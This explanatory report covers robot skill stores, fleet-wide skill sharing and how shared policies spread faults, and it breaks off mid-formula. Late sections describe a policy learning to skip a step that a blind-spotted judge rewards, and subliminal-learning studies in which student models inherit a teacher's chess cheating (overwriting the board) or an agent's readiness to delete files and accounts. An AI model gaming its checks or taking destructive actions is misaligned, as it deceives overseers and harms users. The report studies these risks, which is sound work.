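AgiBot, whose robots packed the phones in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, introduced Link Craft in October 2025. EHangzhou's *Humanoid robots get an app store, lowering barrier to play, creativity* describes it as a free platform for creating robot performances without writing code. AgiBot aimed to turn humanoids into entertaining consumer products. Unlike UniStore, which mainly distributes motions, Link Craft is mainly a tool for making them.

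LimX Dynamics, a robot maker in Shenzhen, released a Skill Store together with a set of authoring tools called Skill Studio on November 30, 2026. 智东西's *逐际动力最新发布技能商城，5分钟就能教会机器人新动作* (2026) reports that a user can film a movement with a phone and have a robot reproduce it. The tool handles two or three minutes of movement, and training usually takes under ten minutes. Skill Studio supports five configurations of LimX robots, including humanoids and a two-armed machine, so a developer can adapt one skill to several of them.

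At the launch, LimX's founder, Zhang Wei, asked a robot to hand over some water from a table, but it couldn't. Zhang then added an object-grasping skill through the store, and the robot picked up the water and passed it to him. This is closer to useful work than a dance, because the robot has to locate an object and grasp it. But it was one demonstration on the company's own stage, and it doesn't show how often the skill works with other objects or in other rooms.

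In February 2026 Ambi Robotics, an American maker of parcel-sorting robots, began to license four skills to selected partners: identifying items, inspecting them, picking them up and placing them precisely. All four depend on one large model, PRIME-1. SiliconANGLE's *Ambi Robotics advances physical AI by licensing its hard-earned robot skills* (2026) traces the skills to more than 250,000 hours of production and 150 million parcels, or about 600 parcels an hour. The company's chief technology officer, Jeff Mahler, led the work on Dex-Net 2.0.

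Ambi says the skills work on any warehouse robot. That is more plausible than for a dance, since recognising a parcel or choosing where to grip it doesn't depend on the length of an arm's links. But the company published no success rates on other makers' machines, and a partner still needs a gripper and a controller that can carry out the chosen grip.

Physical Intelligence, which developed RECAP, and another American company, Generalist, opened waiting lists in October 2026 for access to their best models over the internet. A customer's robot sends camera images and sensor readings and receives a list of actions. The customer never receives the model's weights, so the company can change or withdraw the model at any time. Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* points out that Google had offered a similar waiting list for over a year.

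Telekinesis' *The First Large-Scale Agentic Skill Library for Robotics* presents a library for engineers, including modules for finding objects in 3D images, planning a path and controlling an arm. An AI agent or a programmer combines the modules into a task, much as ASPIRE's agents called ready-made functions. Telekinesis, which grew out of a laboratory at the Technical University of Darmstadt, has opened the first modules to early users.

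### Open recordings on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people publish AI models and datasets. In 2024 it released LeRobot, free software for robot learning with a common format for recordings. Each dataset contains tables of joint readings and commands for every time step, video from each camera, and a description of the robot. Anyone with an account can upload a dataset or a trained policy without approval. Unitree publishes software that converts recordings from its humanoids to the LeRobot format.

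Mustafa Shukor and colleagues tested the value of these uploads in *SmolVLA* (2025). They trained a small VLA on 481 community datasets with about 23,000 episodes, most of them from a cheap hobbyist arm. On real tasks with that type of arm, the model's success rate was 78%, compared with 52% without the community data.

The researchers first had to clean up the recordings. Some contributors had described the task in one vague word or left a placeholder, so the researchers used another AI model to write new descriptions from the video. Contributors had also named their cameras inconsistently, so the researchers sorted the views by hand. LeRobot's format ensures that a program can open a file, but it doesn't ensure that the label is accurate or that "camera 1" shows the same view in different laboratories.

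| Place | Contents | Who can add to it | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniStore | Packaged motions, and datasets for training | Unitree and outside developers | Unitree G1 |
| Link Craft | Motions and performances | Users, without coding | AgiBot humanoids |
| LimX Skill Store | Motions and object-handling skills | Users and developers | Several LimX models |
| Ambi's AI Skill Suite | Four warehouse skills | Ambi only | Partners' warehouse robots |
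| LeRobot on Hugging Face | Recordings and network weights | Anyone with an account | Many makes, though each set of weights fits particular robots |

### The Robot App Store of 2011

Unitree called UniStore the world's first app store for humanoid tasks and actions, but the Robot App Store, an earlier independent website, supported robots including Nao, a small humanoid. It opened to developers in August 2011 and to the public a few months later. Developers submitted programs for approval and kept 70% of the sale price.

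The site listed 13 robots, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner, Lego's Mindstorms kit and a toy dinosaur called Pleo. The robots accepted different kinds of program. For instance, a Java program could control a Roomba, while Pleo accepted only its own format. The store put all these programs in one catalogue but did not make any of them work on another robot.

The new stores have three advantages. Their customers own thousands of robots of nearly the same design, so one upload can reach many of them. The company that runs the store also makes the robot and its control software, so it can offer one-click installation. And people no longer have to program a movement, because software can produce a policy from a video or a motion recording. Incompatibility between robots is still a problem, though, because each manufacturer's store serves only its own robots.

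### China's shared training centres

In China, robots from different companies also train in shared centres. eWeek's *Inside China’s Push to Build a Shared ‘Super Brain’ for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes one of 5,000 square metres in Shanghai's Zhangjiang district, with more than 100 robots. They train on about 45 skills, such as folding clothes, tidying shelves and wiping surfaces, and repeat some actions up to 600 times a day. At that rate, a single robot working eight hours would have 48 seconds for each repetition, including putting everything back.

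At some of these centres, trainers wear virtual reality headsets and steer the robots' arms with controllers. Qu Qiongbin, one of the trainers, said that the recordings go to the cloud and that a robot learns from them only after someone approves them. People, rather than other robots, therefore supply the technique, as they did for GR00T 2.

The long-term plan, not yet achieved, is to merge the recordings into a "super brain" that could pass skills to a new robot of any make. This would be a shared policy on a much larger scale than AgiBot's 96-robot fleet. It would also have to work across many different bodies, and mixing more kinds of robot raises the risk of negative transfer.

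eWeek's account names no owner of the recordings and no common data standard. Ownership would determine whether a company that sends ten robots to the centre can use everyone's recordings or only its own, and whether it can take them along when it leaves. A standard would have to cover more than the file format, since the common format of Open X-Embodiment had left the robots' coordinate systems unaligned.

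Common interfaces could save a lot of work. Training 45 skills separately for each of ten kinds of robot would take 450 jobs. If every robot accepted the same commands, engineers could train each skill once and build one adapter for each kind of robot, which would take 55 jobs. AgiBot has announced plans to work with the OpenAtom Foundation, a Chinese open-source organisation, on common technical interfaces and joint testing, according to Global Times' *Chinese humanoid robot maker, funds pledge at least 1b yuan* (2026). RoboEarth's standard commands were intended to save work in the same way.

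### How general the stores are

These stores offer a much narrower range of skills than companies imply when they present them as a way to give a robot almost any ability. When UniStore opened fully, Unitree's own examples were dancing, boxing and striding. TechRadar describes Unitree's robots as mostly running through canned routines, with little ability to deal with the unexpected. 极客公园's *宇树10周年，王兴兴：我劝你相信AI* (2026), reported from Unitree's conference in October 2026, says that guiding and entertaining visitors were probably still the largest uses for humanoids and four-legged robots.

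A dance is a good first product for a skill store because the robot doesn't have to handle any objects. It doesn't need to find a cup, judge its weight or notice if it slips. For the same reason, learning a hundred dances would bring a robot no closer to clearing a table, so the number of skills in a store is a poor measure of the range of work its robots can do.

UniStore's compatibility check is also simpler than RoboEarth's. It matches an item to a robot model and a software version, which is enough because all the store's robots are G1s and a dance depends little on the robot's surroundings. For a skill such as loading a dishwasher, the buyer would also need to know which dishes and dishwashers it had worked with, and how often it had failed.

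"Repository of motions" is a fair description of UniStore and Link Craft. Ambi's suite covers more varied objects but only one line of work. LeRobot has the widest range of robots but mostly provides material for training. LimX's store could become more general if developers fill it with skills like the one Zhang demonstrated, but it was days old at the start of December.

### Why companies share and why they hold back

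Zhang's argument for sharing is that the physical world is too varied for any one company to understand every use. Li Qinglin, who represents the engineering community TurkeyBro, told Global Times that even with 10 billion yuan, a single manufacturer would struggle to develop applications for so many industries. Shi Fan, who researches robots at the National University of Singapore, thinks open tools let more teams build on existing work, and also create a community that knows the manufacturer's platform.

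Robot makers also have a commercial reason to share skills. 徐 and 刘 (2026) report in *宇树科技正预研物理AI自进化大模型* that Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said its partners were helping open-source algorithms spread through robots faster. Unitree earns money by selling robots, so it benefits when a free motion makes the G1 more attractive. 极客公园 extends this reasoning to AI models, arguing that if companies such as OpenAI and Google supply ever better and cheaper models for robots, the advantage goes to whoever can build reliable hardware at the lowest price.

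Other companies share a skill to get data in return. Ambi expects its licences to bring in revenue and more recordings for PRIME-1. Zhao Tongyang, the founder of the humanoid maker EngineAI, hopes that data from partners' applications will help developers improve the machines and attract more partners. EngineAI and several industry funds have promised such partners at least 1 billion yuan. In such arrangements, one company may collect the data from a skill that many others use.

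Companies have the strongest case for keeping robot skills secret when those skills are their competitive advantage. eWeek's article on UniStore reports that industrial users may not want to share motion models that give them an edge over competitors, and that outside code could make robots vulnerable. Understanding Robots adds that a company can earn more by controlling hardware, software and deployment itself if the product succeeds. The humanoid maker Figure, for example, has talked only about selling its robots and its AI together. Keeping everything in-house makes entry harder for newcomers and slows the industry as a whole.

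Recordings are also expensive. At Encord's top price of $1,000 an hour, a company that uploaded 1,000 hours of teleoperation would give its rivals $1 million worth of data. A dance costs far less to make and reveals nothing about a customer's factory, which may be another reason the public stores have so many dances. AgiBot, however, has released recordings of expert demonstrations and of people correcting its robots at work. The corrections were the more valuable kind of data in *SOP*.

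## December 2026: how fast a skill spreads

Boston Dynamics began production of its factory humanoid Atlas in January 2026. Boston Dynamics (2026) announced that once one Atlas has learned a task, the task "can immediately be replicated across the entire fleet of robots". The American company Figure AI similarly claims in *Ramping Figure 03 Production* that it can send new behaviours to all its robots simultaneously. Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, said that children each have to learn to walk, "but our robots can share a neural network" (quoted in Shimabukuro, 2026, *Fleet Learning in AI Humanoids*).

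Boston Dynamics gave no measurement to support its claim, and no customer had a fleet it could measure yet. The first Atlas fleets were due to ship in the following months to Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, and to Google DeepMind. Boston Dynamics (2026) used softer wording in its Atlas spec sheet, writing that a new task can "easily be deployed" across a customer's robots and that adapting Atlas to a customer's application takes less than a day. The first Atlas to learn a task also needs people to teach it. The Decoder reports that employees guide it through tasks using virtual reality headsets and motion capture suits.

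### Where the time goes

The time before a new skill works on another robot has four parts:

T = learning + fitting + testing + sending.

The number of robots that end up with the skill is the size of the fleet multiplied by the share that can run it.

AgiBot's phone-packing experiment gives a rough idea of how the time divides between practice, testing and sending. Its 96 robots practised for almost seven hours, after people had supplied demonstrations and corrections. The final test had 120 trials. At two and a half minutes each, split between the two held-out robots, these would take two and a half hours, not counting resets. The policy ran on servers, so the robots didn't have to download it. If they had needed to download a 15-gigabyte network like OpenVLA, a connection of 100 megabits a second would have delivered it in 20 minutes, about 3% of a total of nearly ten hours.

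| Part | What takes the time | Effect of shared learning |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Demonstrations, practice and training | Shortens it, with smaller savings as the fleet grows |
| Fitting | Adapting to another body, or to a site's equipment and layout | Little is needed for identical robots at similar sites; otherwise it can reduce the examples needed |
| Testing | Trials and resets | Several robots can divide the trials, but the number of trials stays the same |
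| Sending | Download and installation | None; this part is usually short already |
| Share able to run it | Suitable hands, cameras, processor and software | None; owners have to upgrade or replace robots |

"Immediately" is therefore a fair description of copying a finished policy to an identical robot, but not of the steps before that. Even copying can be slow on a bad network. If 100 robots each download 15 gigabytes over one shared gigabit-per-second connection, the last one finishes after more than three hours, though a local server could download the file once and pass it on. The recordings that robots upload are larger. Figure AI's *Introducing Figure 03* describes a wireless link of 10 gigabits per second for uploading the fleet's data, which could transfer a terabyte in about 13 minutes at full speed.

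New hardware can't be sent over a network, so an old robot can't use a behaviour that depends on a new fingertip sensor until somebody fits the sensor. Figure tracks failures in the field and reports them to its engineers, who revise the parts. It also runs fleet-wide upgrades and recalls to keep older robots current.

### What eight stations buy

Shared learning shortens the search for a working policy, but it uses more robot time. In the Push-T test by Xiao and colleagues, eight stations cut the time from about five hours to two. The speed-up was

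5 / 2 = 2.5,

so eight stations worked at 2.5 / 8, or 31%, of the efficiency of one. Total use rose from 5 station-hours to 16. Each hour saved cost almost four extra station-hours.

To estimate what more stations would do, suppose part of the work takes a fixed time, a, and the rest, b, divides evenly among n stations:

T(n) = a + b / n.

The two measurements give a + b = 5 and a + b/8 = 2, so b is about 3.4 hours and a is about 1.6. Sixteen stations would then finish in 1.8 hours. The extra eight would save 13 minutes and raise total use to about 29 station-hours. Adding more stations could not get the time below 1.6 hours.

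Two measurements can't confirm that formula. If each doubling of the stations cut the time by the same percentage instead, sixteen would need about 1.5 hours. Either way, the savings shrink as stations are added. The formula may even underestimate how long large teams take, because it leaves out the time agents spend reading one another's work.

Using eight stations may still be worthwhile. They use 11 more station-hours than one station but deliver the policy three hours earlier, so they save robot time overall if at least four other robots are waiting for it. If 1,000 robots are waiting, the company gains 3,000 robot-hours of work for those 11 station-hours. It also pays for more AI use than it would with one station.

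But saving those three hours matters less when fitting and testing take a long time. If they take another 24 hours, eight stations cut the total from 29 hours to 26, or by about 10%.

### Robots in service

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, publishes the most established count of robots. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* gives 5 million industrial robots in operation at the end of 2025 and forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026. DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile* gives more exact totals of 5.08 million in operation and 603,000 installed during 2025. The IFR also reports that companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

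Few of these machines could download a new skill right away. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes most industrial robots in Chinese factories as fixed, single-purpose machines. Some could run a learned policy if their owners added cameras and a suitable computer, but the IFR's totals don't show how many already have them. If a skill needed a new arm design, it could reach only about 12% of the robots in service by the end of a year, even if every industrial robot installed that year had the new arm.

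Companies most often promise skill sharing for humanoids, and there are far fewer of these robots. The research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 shipped in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The IFR's first count was about 7,000, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. The IFR leaves out consumer and military robots, which may explain part of the gap.

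Estimates for the first half of 2026 also disagree. Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış (Yakında İşletmelerde Görmeye Başlayacağız)* gives the figures of the market researcher IDC, while Counterpoint Research (2026) and TechNode (2026) have lower totals:

| Source | All humanoids | AgiBot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, in Webtekno | about 25,000 | 8,600 | 5,000 |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 |
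| TechNode | about 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 |

IDC has the highest total but the lowest figure for Unitree, so different definitions of a humanoid don't fully explain the differences between the sources. All three report that shipments grew several times over in a year and that AgiBot led.

According to the latest figures, in IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026. Adding Omdia's total for 2025 gives about 51,000, or 1% of the number of industrial robots. About three-quarters of these humanoids shipped in 2026, so new hardware becomes common much faster among them than in factories full of older arms. But they come from many makers, so they don't form one fleet.

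Most of these humanoids work outside factories. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, performance, research and data production. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and logistics for 5%, or roughly 4,000 robots together. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70%, which is compatible with Counterpoint's figures only if "commercial" includes paid performances. By the third quarter, most of the growth came from robots serving visitors and customers in places like parks and shops, while manufacturing and logistics projects were still proofs of concept.

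### Production plans and deliveries

Some of the companies that talk most about shared learning have delivered few robots. The Spokesman-Review lists several American production plans as of June 2026, and they look very different beside the delivery figures:

| Company | Plan, capacity or orders | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Capacity for 1 million Optimus robots a year | A few hundred at most in 2025 |
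| Figure | One robot an hour, with a goal of 12,000 a year | Dozens in the first half of 2026 |
| 1X | 10,000 preorders for its home robot Neo | None by June 2026 |
| Boston Dynamics | A Hyundai factory for 30,000 robots a year, not all of them necessarily Atlas | Atlas not yet in large-scale use in September 2026 |

At one robot an hour, a factory that never stopped would build 8,760 a year, so Figure would have to build faster than that to meet its goal. Its low delivery count doesn't prove that the factory stood idle, because a company can keep robots for its own tests and training. But the robots it keeps don't provide experience from many customers' sites.

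### Learning from one video

In August 2026, Skild AI presented a different way to spread a skill. Its S1 model, the one that also learned football, watches a video of a person doing a task and then does the task itself without being retrained. The video is part of the model's input, like a written request to a chatbot. Researchers call this in-context learning.

According to Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, a demonstration was the only description of the task in each training episode, and it sometimes involved a different room, camera angle or body. To predict the right movements, the network had to infer the demonstrator's goal and how much of the task was already done.

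In one test, Skild's staff began recording at 9:16 p.m., finished a video of someone potting a plant at 9:22, and had the robot working on the task at 9:27. S1 had never trained on potting plants. It also made pancakes and pour-over coffee, tasks that took up to ten minutes. The 11 minutes don't include arranging the scene, which took longer, or the earlier training on as much as 100,000 hours of data. Skild spends three times as much on checking data as on collecting it.

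The company compared S1 with a model that had the same training data and nearly the same design but received written instructions. On new tasks, S1 succeeded at 66% of steps and the other model at 9%. The second model needed further training on about 380 demonstrations of the new task to match what S1 did with one video. NVIDIA, whose computers Skild uses, reports that collecting that many could take a person 50 to 100 hours. With 2,000 demonstrations, the second model reached 86%, well above S1's 66%.

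These rates are for single steps, and a useful job needs all of them. If a task has five steps and each has a separate 66% chance, the robot completes the task with probability

0.66⁵ ≈ 0.13.

At 86% per step the result is 47%. To finish nine tasks in ten, the robot would need about 98% per step.

The steps may not be independent. If they are, but some are harder than others, an average of 66% gives less than 13% for the whole task. If failures cluster in a few attempts, the rate could be much higher, up to 66%. We can't tell from Skild's average which case applies. When S1 failed a step, a person corrected the problem so that the next step could be graded. A robot working alone would have to recover from its own mistake, which S1 often tries to do.

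If this kind of learning improves, stores of finished skills may matter less. A warehouse could film a task with its own boxes and shelves instead of downloading a policy trained on someone else's, which would shorten both learning and fitting. S1 could handle objects that had moved or differed from those in the video, but its success fell significantly when the new layout required a different plan, such as using the other arm for half the actions. A new video filmed in that layout could show the plan it needs.

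The stored skill might then be the video itself. It is small, people can watch it, and any robot running S1 could receive it. One robot's successful attempt could in principle serve as the video for another, since S1's training included demonstrations by different bodies. But a video's usefulness depends on the model that interprets it. For a job that a thousand robots will repeat all day, it may be better to collect 2,000 demonstrations and reach an 86% success rate than to use one video and reach 66%, though even 86% is too low for most paid work.

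### Whether working robots speed up their own improvement

Adcock and Skild expect working robots to produce recordings that improve the policy, and the better policy to attract customers who put more robots to work. Skild calls this a data flywheel. Adcock thinks it could produce "a winner-take-all market" because the company with the largest fleet would keep improving faster than its rivals.

Some evidence supports this. In Skild's test, success on new tasks rose as the training data grew from 1,000 hours to 100,000, and larger fleets produced better policies in AgiBot's phone-packing experiment. According to NVIDIA, Skild had more than 60 deployment partnerships and was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year ten months after its first commercial deployment. On one production line, a robot running Skild's software installs parts in a computer system and fastens 16 screws.

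Starting the loop is harder. Tesla could collect driving data from cars that people had bought to drive themselves, but a humanoid that can't yet do its job has no similar use. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, acknowledged in February 2026 that the company can't "just deploy Optimus [robots] that don't work and then get the data that way". He proposes an "Optimus Academy", where at least 10,000 robots would practise without customers. They would make plenty of attempts, though mostly in rooms that Tesla had arranged. Chinese buyers are already doing something similar. IDC lists government-backed "robot schools", which produce training data, among the main reasons for the high demand for humanoids.

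Others expect hardware and daily operation to determine the pace. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* argues that humanoids have to match existing automation on speed, energy use and maintenance costs. MERICS cites an assessment that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". At that rate, replacing one worker for a shift takes two robots, which cost about $59,000 at IDC's average price. Carmakers' trials mostly involve fewer than a hundred robots per company. Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, says many of the humanoids sold in 2025 weren't doing productive work. Robert Playter, then the head of Boston Dynamics, said people would still have to manage and maintain the machines.

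Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, explain why more experience may not lead to steady improvement. For example, an arm that keeps missing the same grasp may collect more examples of grasps it already does well, or learn a better prediction of contact that its controller can't use. A correction may stop working when somebody replaces the gripper, and long practice may wear the gripper out. They also note that extra data from robots working alone often brings modest gains that level off, and can sometimes make a policy worse.

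Even a loop that works can slow down near the reliability that customers want. Suppose each doubling of useful experience removes 40% of the remaining failures, about the rate in AgiBot's phone-packing fleets. Going from 10% failures to 1% then takes

log(0.1) / log(0.6) ≈ 4.5 doublings,

or 23 times as much experience. Going from 1% to 0.1% takes another 23 times as much. If useful experience quadrupled every year, as humanoid shipments nearly did in the year to mid-2026, each of those steps would take a little over two years. The 40% comes from one task in one building, so the real rate could be very different, but fast growth in robot numbers clearly doesn't guarantee equally fast growth in reliability.

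Work at real sites can reveal failures that laboratories miss. The Chinese company Galbot runs robots in shops, where products change often and the robots have to work around the clock. It uses records of real sales to improve its system. Reliability takes time because the company discovers some problems only after it has installed the robots. Ulrik Hansen, a co-founder of Encord, expects people to keep taking control remotely when robots get things wrong.

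Contracts also limit the loop. Skild can add a customer's recordings to its shared model only where the contract allows it, so its 60 partnerships may not all contribute data. Its published test varied the total amount of training data but didn't separate out what came from customers' sites. To measure how much customers' recordings improve a model, a company would have to train one model with them and another with the same amount of data from elsewhere, then test both at a site that supplied data to neither.

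## December 2026: how a fault spreads through a shared system

The connection that sends a new skill to every robot also sends any mistake in that skill. Suppose a company has 1,000 robots and each fails on 1% of days. If the failures are unrelated, such as a worn cable in one robot and a loose screw in another, about 10 robots fail each day. The number is between 4 and 16 on 96% of days, and a day with no failures comes about once in 60 years.

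Now suppose all 1,000 robots run the same policy, which fails when low winter sun shines into the cameras. This happens on 1% of days. On most days no robot fails, but on three or four days a year all 1,000 fail together. The average is still 10 failures a day. A company can keep enough technicians and spare robots for 10 failures, but hardly for 1,000.

Most real fleets lie somewhere in between. If N robots each fail with probability p, the variance of the daily number of failures is

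N · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (N − 1) · ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between any two robots' failures. The typical deviation from the average, which is the square root of this, is about 3 robots if ρ is 0 and almost 100 if ρ is 1. At a ρ of only 0.01 it is already 10, so even a slight tendency to fail together triples the swings.

A shared flaw causes many robots to fail at once only if they encounter its trigger at the same time. Winter sun can reach every robot in the building, whereas a crooked box lid turns up at one station at a time.

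### Waymo and the school buses

Driverless taxis already run shared software on public roads, and their makers have to report safety defects. Waymo owns its taxis and updates their driving software over a network. In December 2025 it recalled 3,067 of them because they could drive past a stopped school bus. According to Waymo's filing with the American road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), 100% of these cars had the defect.

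The fault came from two pieces of software that worked badly together. Waymo's cars had long had features that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The older features had not caused this before, so a test of either piece alone might have missed it. Waymo's filing didn't specify whether the fault was in learned weights or hand-written rules, but an update spreads both in the same way.

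Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known case occurred on September 22. The company took 38 days to find the cause and decide on a special update, six more to start sending it, and another 12 to reach the last car, on November 17. The repair went out through the same channel as the fault, and every car had it before Waymo formally decided on a recall. By then the company knew of 12 citations related to the fault, but no collisions.

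It is less clear how well the repair worked. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update was adequate, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

At least one later case had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by American accident investigators, describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a school bus in January 2026. The car sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. This error affected one car, whereas the August release had affected the whole fleet.

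### When the trigger reaches every car

School buses meet cars one at a time, so those failures were scattered over weeks. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 affected many cars together. Fortune (2026) puts Waymo's fleet there at 800 to 1,000 cars. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. This procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. That Saturday, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but so many asked for help at once that a backlog built up, and waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

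Some invented numbers show how suddenly such a backlog can appear. Say 20 assistants can answer 2,400 requests an hour and 1,000 cars normally send one each. If every car starts sending four, requests exceed capacity by 1,600 an hour. After an hour, a new request has to wait

1,600 / 2,400 hours = 40 minutes.

The number of requests quadrupled, but the wait went from almost nothing to 40 minutes.

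Roadworks also caused clusters of failures. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo cars that could drive into motorway construction zones at speed. Five did so in Phoenix on April 19, 2026, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. Waymo restricted motorway driving and updated the software in June. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from motorways after a series of such incidents. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo then stopped motorway service across the country and announced another recall while it was still working on a fix.

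A failure in a shared system can also stop a fleet, even if there is no flaw in what the machines have learned. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis halted on the roads of Wuhan on the evening of March 31, 2026, and that police blamed a "system failure". The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) notes that Baidu had still not explained the cause when China suspended new permits for driverless cars a month later. AgiBot's phone-packing robots, which got their movements from cloud servers, would also have stopped if those servers had failed.

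### A judge with a blind spot

When a fleet of robots learns from its own work, wrongly labeling one robot's attempt as a success can teach the whole fleet to repeat its mistake. Random labeling errors, such as a person occasionally pressing the wrong button, do limited damage because they don't favor any particular behavior. Consistently missing the same kind of mistake is worse because it keeps rewarding that mistake.

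Imagine that a program judges packed phone boxes from a camera that can't see the cable's compartment. It accepts 80% of honest attempts, all of them correctly packed. Attempts that skip the cable are easier, and it accepts 95% of those. At first the robots skip the cable in 1% of attempts, by accident. If each new policy imitates the accepted episodes from the round before, the ratio of skipped to honest attempts grows by a factor of

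0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.19

per round.

| Rounds of training | Attempts that skip the cable | Success according to the program | Boxes correctly packed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 80% | 79% |
| 10 | 5% | 81% | 76% |
| 20 | 24% | 84% | 61% |
| 30 | 64% | 90% | 29% |

The reported success rate rises throughout, so it doesn't reveal the problem. Comparing the robots with one another wouldn't reveal it either, because they all run the same policy and skip the cable equally often. To find the problem, somebody has to open a random sample of boxes or add a second camera.

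*RLDG* reports a small version of this on real robots. The general model copied the specialists' habit of releasing objects early, with worse results. The habit came from the reward for speed, not a mislabelled episode, and the experiment took place in a laboratory rather than across a working fleet. But a flaw in the scoring still passed from one robot policy to another.

### Skills outside their tested conditions

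A skill that works in tested conditions can still fail in untested ones. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected the water and slowed down, which might have been enough for a puddle, but it didn't stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 cars with this behavior.

Waymo had not finished a fix, so it restricted when and where its cars could drive. It used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that might flood, and applied these restrictions to the whole fleet the same day. They protected thousands of other cars within hours of one car's bad experience, which would be impossible with separately programmed machines.

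Robots that handle objects have the same weakness. The VLA in *WetRobo*, for example, failed in the second laboratory. A skill library can spread this kind of failure if its entries don't state the conditions they were tested under, or if those conditions change and nobody rechecks the entries.

### Traits hidden in training data

A model can also pick up a trait that a person can't find in its training data. Researchers call this subliminal learning. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love owls and have it write sequences of numbers. They then train the student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on those numbers. The student comes to prefer owls, though the data never mention them.

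*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. An instruction to love owls shifts the numbers inside the teacher's network in a consistent direction, roughly

h → h + v,

where h is the network's internal state and v is the shift. This slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. The student learns to imitate them by acquiring a similar shift, and the love of owls comes with it. In a different network, the same direction needn't have anything to do with owls.

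More worrying traits can pass this way too. Dubiński and colleagues made a teacher model cheat at computer chess, for example by overwriting the board, and trained student models only on number sequences the teacher had written. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

An experiment with software agents comes closer to robotics because the student learned from records of actions. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a teacher to delete files and accounts too readily. They recorded it doing harmless tasks, such as listing folders, and threw out every record that mentioned deletion. Students trained on the rest chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, against 1.2% for the untrained model. The students' rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training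 runs. Part of the increase was a general effect of this kind of training. When the agents could investigate before acting, that part disappeared, but the effect of the teacher's bias remained.

Other researchers consider the effect fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depends on LoRA, a low-compute form of training that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. In one test, a student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when it got the same opening instruction as in training, but in 12.9% without that instruction. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

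Transfer also usually requires the teacher and student to come from the same model, though *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a case of transfer between different models when the training questions covered a wide range of subjects.

None of these experiments involved a robot. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) comes closest. It found that training a student model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for cats also changed how the student represented unrelated pictures. VLAs are built on models that link pictures and text, so they could show a similar effect. To test this, researchers could give one policy a harmless quirk, such as always approaching a cup from the left, remove every episode that shows the quirk, and train a second copy on the rest.

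The risk would depend on where a robot's data came from. People supplied GR00T 2's training data, so it had no teacher model of this kind. ASPIRE's agents read skills as text, which doesn't change their weights. The closest match to the laboratory conditions is a fleet in which copies of one VLA record the episodes used to train its next version. Keeping only successful episodes wouldn't remove a hidden trait, since a robot with the trait can still succeed at its task. Model collapse, by contrast, narrows what a model can do, which a test of rare cases can reveal.

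### Limiting the damage

One remedy is to run several different policies. If the 1,000 robots were split evenly among four policies with unrelated flaws, each triggered on 1% of days, the average would still be 10 failures a day. Failures would occur on about 4% of days, but usually only 250 robots would fail together instead of all 1,000.

This variety lowers each robot's success rate. AgiBot's results for fleets of 16 and 32 suggest that if it had split its 96 phone-packing robots into four fleets of 24 that shared nothing, they would have succeeded between 86.7% and 92.5% of the time instead of 98.3%. Fewer robots would fail at the same time, but each would fail four to eight times as often. The company could avoid that loss by training all four policies on the same recordings, but then a mislabelled episode would reach all of them.

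Staged release, in which a company sends an update to a few robots first, keeps the rest safe if the fault shows up early. For a fault that depends on the day's conditions, what matters is mainly the length of the trial. If the trigger occurs on 1% of days, the chance of seeing it in d days is

1 − 0.99^d,

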